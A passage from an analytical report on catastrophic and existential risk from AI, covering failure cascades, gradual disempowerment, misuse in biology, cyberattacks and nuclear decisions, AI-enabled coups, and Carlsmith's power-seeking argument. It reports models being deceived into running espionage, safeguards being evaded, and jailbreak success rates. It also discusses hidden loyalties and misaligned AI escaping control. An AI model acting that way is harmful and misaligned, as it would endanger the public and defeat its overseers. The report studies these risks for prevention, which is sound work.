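Sienicki and Sienicki express existential risk as the sum of two probabilities. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity then suffers at least one of the three existential outcomes. The second is the chance of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, for instance through a gradual handover of power. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity would have a 95% chance of coming through it without an existential outcome. The first probability is then 0.5%. If loss of control without a catastrophe has a 1% chance, the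 total is 1.5%, and a government that prepared only for catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

### Permanence is easier to argue for than to observe

No human could observe that humanity had gone extinct. After a collapse or a loss of power, people could observe only that they had not recovered so far. The city of Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century and a few tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages. A resident in the year 900 could have cited centuries of evidence that the city would never be so large again, but its population passed a million in the twentieth century.

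How long a world dictatorship has lasted can show that it isn't fragile, but is poor evidence of whether it is permanent or only very durable. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new world dictatorship is permanent, and a 90% chance that it is vulnerable, with a 1% risk of falling each year. If it is still in power after 500 years, the probability that it is permanent rises to about 94%, because a vulnerable regime would almost certainly have fallen by then. But if a vulnerable regime would have only a 0.1% risk of falling each year, the probability after 500 years is just 15%.

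It can also be unclear when an existential catastrophe began. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh argues that smaller disruptions could instead build up until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also applies the term to slow-moving cases, using Ord's own discussion of climate change as an example. If people lost control over several decades, they might never be able to identify the year when the loss became irreversible.

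Evidence that a harm is permanent therefore has to come mainly from understanding why recovery is impossible. People accept that a burnt manuscript is lost for good because they know what fire does to paper. A comparable argument about a dictatorship would have to show, for example, that its machines could detect every conspiracy, that its power did not depend on a ruler who would die, and that no rival could develop better technology. These claims can be examined before such a dictatorship exists, but they concern systems that nobody has built, so the conclusion will be much less certain than the one about the manuscript.

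This also limits how anyone could check a forecast. If someone predicts that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2036, judges in that year could establish whether people still controlled the most important systems, but they would have to rely on the same kind of argument as the forecaster to decide whether people could ever regain control.

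## How a local failure could spread to the whole world

Most failures stay local. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day, a case Willis and colleagues cite as a warning about automated finance. The loss nearly destroyed Knight, but its competitors kept trading and investors rescued the firm within a week.

Few hazards seem able to escalate into a global catastrophe. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 302 known hazards and picked out ten that could, including pandemics, wars between states and disruption of infrastructure. AI was not on the list, but respondents named it and climate change as forces that could make many other hazards worse. The selection is rough, since a hazard needed only five responses to be considered.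 The briefing also does not explain how AI would get from today's harms to a catastrophe, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that warnings about AI rarely describe this step by step.

### From a blackout to a failed recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki divide escalation into an initiating failure, its spread, feedback, a loss of coordination, and a failure to recover. Such a sequence could start with an attack that Willis and colleagues mention, in which fake discount notices persuade households to use electricity at the busiest hour. If an attacker used AI to send these notices to a million households and the surge in demand blacked out a city, the blackout would be the initiating failure. It would matter because so much depends on electricity. A larger failure in an isolated system, such as a cinema chain's bookings, would matter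 less.

A blackout spreads to other services when the backup batteries at phone masts run down and petrol stations can't pump fuel. Feedback begins when repair crews, who need phones and fuel, work more slowly, which prolongs the blackout and shuts down more masts. Coordination breaks down if nobody can find out which hospital should get the city's generators first, or if forged emergency instructions send crews to the wrong substations. Recovery fails if the means of repair run out before the damage is fixed. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so a region that lost dozens would depend on factories elsewhere. The crisis could become global only if those factories failed too.

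Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the process can stop or reverse at any stage, and that evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. In August 2003, an alarm program failed at an electricity company in Ohio, and the company's operators did not notice that power lines were sagging into trees. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators' ignorance made the failure worse, but coordination did not break down, and most people had electricity again within about two days.

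### How many failures follow from one

A branching model, of the kind epidemiologists use, shows what separates a failure that fizzles out from one that keeps going. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R × R, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the original failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the spread stops on its own only by chance. For example, if R is 1.5 and the number of further failures each failure causes varies randomly (in a Poisson distribution), about 42% of chains die out. The rest continue until R falls, for instance because few unaffected systems remain or engineers disconnect their networks.

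The formula suggests how a society could become fragile without noticing. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average chain grows from 2 failures to 2.5, which hardly anyone would detect. The same rise from 0.89 to 0.99 lengthens the average chain from 9 failures to 100. The formula also shows the value of what Stauffer and colleagues call "circuit-breaker" actions, which slow or halt an escalating disaster. Cutting R from 1.2 to 0.8 would turn a potentially endless chain into one that averages five failures.

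R is fixed in the model, but feedback can raise it during a crisis, as repair crews tire and spare parts run out. A chain that starts with an R of 0.9 may therefore end up with a higher one.

### When everyone relies on the same AI model

The branching model also assumes that failures pass from one victim to the next and are otherwise independent. Neither assumption holds if many institutions rely on the same AI model.

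Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to decide which patients need treatment first, and each hospital's system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital fails each year, and its neighbours can take its patients. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. But if all the hospitals use one model, and its faults affect them all at once, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail together. The average is one failure a year in both cases, so an official who looked only at averages would see no difference between them.

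In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, the computers that crashed had all received the same faulty update. No computer infected another, so the reproduction number R was effectively zero, and cutting the connections between them would not have helped.

Safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. If a model that writes software and a model that checks it each miss a dangerous error 1% of the time, independently, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a blind spot they share, both will miss it about 11 times in 10,000. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is entering biological research, cyber operations and military decisions. A shared flaw could therefore cause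 failures at the same time in fields that used to fail separately.

Sharing a model also has advantages, because developers can test one widely used model more thoroughly than a hundred obscure ones, and a single correction reaches every user. Sharing may therefore reduce the average number of failures but make the worst year much worse. Buying from several developers would reduce that danger only if their models had different faults, which is far from certain when the developers train them on much the same text.

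### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually a superintelligent system taking over the world. The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and acquires ever more computing power and raw materials to do so. Each acquisition makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing in the system counteracts this growth.

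According to the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. In the branching model, a decisive catastrophe starts with R far above 1, while in an accumulative one R rises slowly over the years while each incident still looks manageable.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while each government is dealing with its own crisis.

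The scenario shows clearly how distrust could turn a blackout into something worse. It is less convincing as an example of small harms adding up to an existential one, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. It is also set in 2040, four years after the ten-year risk window ends, though Kasirzadeh offers it as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

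Humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's societies are far more closely connected, and cites the way Covid-19 spread from one region to disrupt the whole world. Covid-19 is evidence that a local problem can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. The same connections also carried vaccines to most countries within about a year and a half of the first cases.

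Kasirzadeh recommends central, international monitoring of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe. To guard against an accumulative one, regulators in each sector would watch for local damage and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across banks. On the accumulative view, work on fraud, surveillance or biased software can also reduce existential risk, so people who disagree about extinction have a reason to support some of the same measures.

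### Institutions that no longer need people

A catastrophe might not need a failure to start it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxes on wages has an interest in keeping its citizens healthy and employed, and even brutal regimes have tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic needs.

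If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people's labor and lose one reason to look after them. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes employers rely on AI even sooner. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could demand laws to protect their position, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money opposing those laws.

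Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to 6%, they would earn as much in total as before but direct a much smaller share of economic activity. This relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

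Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test of this argument. Their governments need little tax from their citizens, and many are autocratic. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, but Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, army and ministries. No country has yet been able to do without such workers, so the central step of the argument is untested. The argument is stronger on why companies and governments would be tempted to replace people than on why nobody could ever reverse the result.

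### Resistance, repair and defence

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People organise when they lose their jobs or their say in politics. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and labour protections differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

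The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating harm includes partial recoveries, but fairer to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss revolt only briefly. Although the examples show that people resist, they don't show that resistance succeeds. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the power looms stayed. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage, so resistance is most likely to work while human labour is still valuable. Jedlička adds that conflict over AI could cause some of the worst disruption, even before the most advanced systems arrive.

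Societies also learn from their failures. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid mandatory. This is a good reason to doubt that small failures will simply pile up. But learning works best when failures are survivable and far enough apart for people to make repairs. Spare capacity also costs money, which a company in close competition may prefer to save, though Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience is a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. A repair can also create a new shared weakness. For example, the CrowdStrike software that brought down organisations' computers was software they had bought to protect themselves from attacks.

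AI can help defenders by finding flaws in software before attackers do, and Willis and colleagues expect it to improve detection of pandemics and asteroids. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more may depend on the target. A large technology company can install a fix within hours, while a town with one computer technician may take months. AI could close this gap if it did the technician's work, though thousands of towns might then rely on the same defensive model.

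Willis and colleagues hold that whether AI turns disruption into global catastrophe will depend less on revolutionary new abilities than on existing economies, governments and infrastructure, and specifically on "the weaknesses and connectedness of those systems". This partly agrees with the accumulative hypothesis, since Kasirzadeh also puts the danger in weakened, connected systems. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, has said he is concerned about "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", according to a RAND newsletter.

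In 2024 Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI's effects would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied. AI systems have since become much more capable, and some have broken into companies without anyone telling them to. But these break-ins did not set off a chain of failures across society, so the evidence for worldwide escalation is still weak.

### What would count as evidence of accumulation

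The average length of a chain of failures would be a better sign of whether harm was accumulating than the number of AI incidents, which could grow just because AI was more widely used and incidents were better reported. If each initial failure went from affecting an average of two organisations, including the first, to affecting five, the formula implies that R had risen from 0.5 to 0.8. If chains became shorter even as AI use grew, that would be evidence against the accumulative hypothesis.

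Slower recovery from small shocks can also be a warning sign. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other natural systems take longer to recover as they approach a tipping point. If towns that took weeks to recover from a cyberattack in 2026 took months to recover from a similar one in 2030, it would suggest that their reserves of money, staff or trust were running down. Hospitals and utilities could also practise working without AI for a day. If they failed these drills more often over time, that would show a loss of resilience before a disaster happened.

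The signs of gradual disempowerment would be a sustained fall in workers' share of income, governments relying less on wage taxes, and policies responding less to what voters want. A fall in workers' share alone would be weak evidence, since voters might still have enough power to redistribute the money. Kasirzadeh treats the choice of early-warning signals as an open question, and nobody knows what levels of these measures would be dangerous.

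None of these measures would give much warning of a fault in a shared model. Chains could stay short and recoveries quick until such a fault made every hospital fail at once. To see that danger in advance, regulators would need to know which hospitals, banks and utilities rely on which models, and whether their backups rely on the same ones.

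## Deliberate use of AI for mass harm or seizure of power

The misuse argument concerns harm that people intend. It has five premises:

1. Some people want to kill on a large scale or take power illegitimately.
2. A lack of skill or manpower now stops them.
3. AI will supply that skill or manpower within the decade.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to compensate.
5. The resulting harm could pass a catastrophic threshold.

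The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thought each one 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five are true at about 17%.

Some groups clearly do want to kill large numbers of people. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. It had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, yet its earlier attempts with biological agents appear to have made nobody ill, which suggests that mass killing with such weapons is difficult, at least for small groups. Very few groups have tried anything similar, probably because most terrorists want supporters or territory and would lose both by killing on that scale.

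Fear of retaliation probably restrains a government with a large biological weapons programme more than lack of skill does. The Soviet Union's programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Some armed groups fall in between, with expertise but too few people. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket. Separate copies of the model wrote code, did research and checked the work. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. AI clearly supplied manpower, but there is no evidence that it produced a working weapon.

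### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public test of whether AI gives beginners dangerous biological skills took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

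Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the difference means very little, and Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help. In the same analysis, the estimated improvement for the whole core sequence was only 1.3, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the benefit.

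AI helped more with partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

The trial was also too small to answer its question reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

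The date of the trial limits what it shows about present risk. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many participants had therefore begun the hands-on work with a plan that could not succeed, so a lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. However, nobody can tell how many participants would have succeeded with better advice, and the reanalysis does not replace repeating the trial with current models.

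Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker: participants received a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it is weak evidence about newer models, and it did not test how much AI helps experts.

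### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, the ability to help make new ones. In its June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the more powerful Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

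Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 either. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this conclusion depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was introduced in May.

OpenAI has a comparable level called "High", and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk. This does not necessarily mean that the models have been shown to reach that level, because a developer can apply a level's safeguards as a precaution. By November 2026 OpenAI was testing more than the ability to answer questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, and another of how much simulated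 laboratory work it can do alone. Such automation could eventually weaken the argument that the need for hands-on skill will protect people, although a simulated laboratory has no contaminated samples or broken equipment.

### Materials, experts and the number of attempts

The main objection to the biological case is that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Experts cited in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, stress that these weapons also require specialised equipment and materials that are hard to get. Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others consulted chatbots about a deadly toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

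This objection is strong for a lone beginner but much weaker for an organisation that already has a laboratory. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told the newspaper that AI amplifies the expertise such organisations already have. Anthropic's five biological cases from 2026 all involved working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes, who reached Claude by evading its regional restrictions. One spent weeks planning research on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers confined that work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In two other cases, involving toxins, the classifiers mostly did not intervene, because the same work could lead to medicines.

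Anthropic does not claim that any of the five intended harm. The cases therefore show that scientists whose work has dangerous applications want these tools and will get around controls to use them, but not that anyone is using Claude to build a weapon.

AI could also increase the number of people able to make a serious attempt, which may matter more than how much it helps each of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that five groups make an attempt in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the total rises only to about 7%, but if AI also increases the number of groups to 50, it rises to about 51%. A small improvement in a trial of individuals could therefore be compatible with a large change in the overall danger. This is also why controls on materials are valuable, since they can stop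 a group however good its advice is.

Biosecurity controls are improving. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also quotes RAND's view that no single safeguard will be enough, so governments should combine limits on access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and preparations to respond.

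The fifth premise is easy to satisfy in biology. An attack that did far less harm than intended could still exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in the American state laws. A new pandemic could kill millions. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that scientists have used AI to design entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and predicting how a new virus would spread among people is much harder.

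### Attacks on computer networks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so AI can do more of the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much a model can do by having it attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

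An earlier version of the same model had completed the first range in only 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* already described as a step up from previous models. So a model can become considerably more dangerous between versions without a new product launch.

The ranges are easier than most real targets because they are small networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences.

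Real campaigns provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the operation had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of it by itself. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

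By September 2026, according to Anthropic, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and looked through what the AI had stolen. One Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents that rewrote its malicious software whenever security products detected it, until the products no longer could. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what happens on its own services, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. But they are strong evidence that attackers no longer need a large skilled team to run a large campaign.

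On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest official rating of a model's cyber abilities so far and a first for the company's models. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Such programs are harder to attack than an undefended range, but easier than an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

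OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should do worse, because repeated attempts attract attention and can get their accounts closed. But attackers who stole or downloaded a comparable model would not face this monitoring.

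### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other software. The company also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5's results are a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but they are not reassuring, because they mean that two companies had reached the same level.

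Finding and fixing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that AI could discover. If its developer fixes 900 of them and an attacker independently finds ten of the 1,000, the chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw is about 65%. If the developer fixes 990, the chance falls to about 10%. AI could make such thorough repairs affordable for the first time, which is the best reason to expect defenders to win in the long run. The years before then are more dangerous, because releasing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can exploit it in organisations that are slow to install the fix.

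The fifth premise is the weakest in the cyber case. The campaigns that Anthropic describes stole data and extorted money, and none came close to killing thousands of people. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 leaves cyber out of its core catastrophic threats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. A capable attacker could plausibly cause a billion dollars of property damage, which would pass the financial threshold in the American state laws. Mass death would require more, such as a long failure of power and water across a large region, and people would be working to restore service throughout.

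### How AI advice could contribute to nuclear war

The five premises don't fit nuclear war well, because the officials who might bring AI into military decisions want to protect their countries, not to cause mass death. Military staffs can use AI to sort satellite images, assess warnings, predict an enemy's moves and draft options for commanders. These uses could raise the chance of nuclear war even if no machine had the authority to launch a weapon.

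An error in an early-warning system could lead to nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Better AI could make such mistakes rarer, but most alarms might still be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99% of days might well think the attack was almost certainly real.

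A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive sooner, so leaders might have only minutes to decide, and haste makes errors harder to catch. AI that analysed warnings faster could give them more time to think. But if both sides used AI to speed up their planning, each might feel pressed to act before the other did. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival nations. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old and the conflicts were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence that AI advice needs testing than of what current systems would recommend.

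A government's mistaken belief that AI could find all of an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers could raise the risk of nuclear war even before a crisis began. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. A government that thought it could find all of the enemy's weapons might be more willing to strike first. The enemy, fearing this, might put its weapons on higher alert, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

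The main objection is that people keep the authority to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These commitments rule out the simplest disaster, in which a machine launches by itself, but they do less to protect against a bad decision by a president who has ten minutes to decide and has seen only an AI's assessment. Petrov could dismiss his computer's warning because he had his own reasons to doubt it and ground radar did not confirm the attack. Keeping people in control therefore also requires evidence that doesn't pass through the same AI, and officers who have practised disagreeing with it.

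A large nuclear war would be catastrophic by almost any threshold, so the fifth premise holds. Estimates of how much AI adds to the risk are mostly guesswork, because governments keep the details of their nuclear systems secret.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

People who want to seize power usually need many others to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens blocked the troops' way, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

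*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. It argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI could do their jobs, a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without persuading them. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the plot or refusing at the crucial moment. The chance that nobody does is less than 1%. If AI cut the number of people needed to 20, that chance would be about 90%.

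Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that this could happen even in established democracies. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They identify three ways in which it would make a coup easier:

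- Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them alone.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others trust, such as one the army uses.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match.

In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Tom Davidson describes three ways a tiny group could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within.

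Institutions would resist. Courts can rule against a leader, regional governments can refuse to cooperate, and foreign governments can impose sanctions. Armies also still consist mostly of people, and replacing enough of them with machines would take years of visible spending. These obstacles make the first two routes hard to complete by 2036. The third route needs fewer machines. A leader could replace reluctant officials with AI one department at a time, perhaps legally, and each replacement would look like an efficiency measure. These changes might never provoke a vote like the one in South Korea, where institutions faced a sudden and obvious coup.

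Institutional resistance, like a strike, depends on human workers, so it weakens as AI replaces them. A court can order the police to protect a parliament, but the order has little effect if the police are machines that answer only to the president. No one is known to have staged a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how power has worked in the past and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

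A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would also have to trust AI systems they could not easily check, and that a misaligned system might take the opportunity to seize power for itself.

A coup could end a country's democracy while killing few people and destroying little property, so it might fall below every numerical threshold for catastrophe. It would be existential only if it led to a permanent world dictatorship.

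Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Sharing the best systems conflicts with the usual remedy for terrorism and crime, which is to keep dangerous abilities away from most people. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a few testers, which kept them from criminals but also created the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. One compromise would be to keep such abilities from the public while letting legislators, courts and independent auditors see who uses them and for what.

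## AI systems that escape human control

AI could also take power from people without anyone intending it. Developers might build capable agents whose goals differ from what they intended, and then be unable to stop those agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided this worry into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true.

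The premises concern AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. The AI must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what it could achieve with power over people. Thorstad (2026) criticises the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but gives its premises convenient names.

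| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | They will have strong reasons to do so | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
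| Disempowerment | This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI probably can't explain the whole increase, because even complete certainty about possibility would raise the product only to 7.9%. He had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises as well.

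His 40% for alignment difficulty reflects two opposing considerations. Training selects systems that score well on something developers can measure, without giving developers direct control over what the systems aim at. But training hard against any power-seeking that developers can observe might remove most of it. His 40% for disempowerment reflects how much worse the permanent defeat of everybody would be than $1 trillion of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

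### What changes if the window closes in 2036

A shorter window most directly lowers the chance that such systems can be built. If someone put that chance at 40% by 2036 and kept Carlsmith's other figures, the total would fall to 3.2%.

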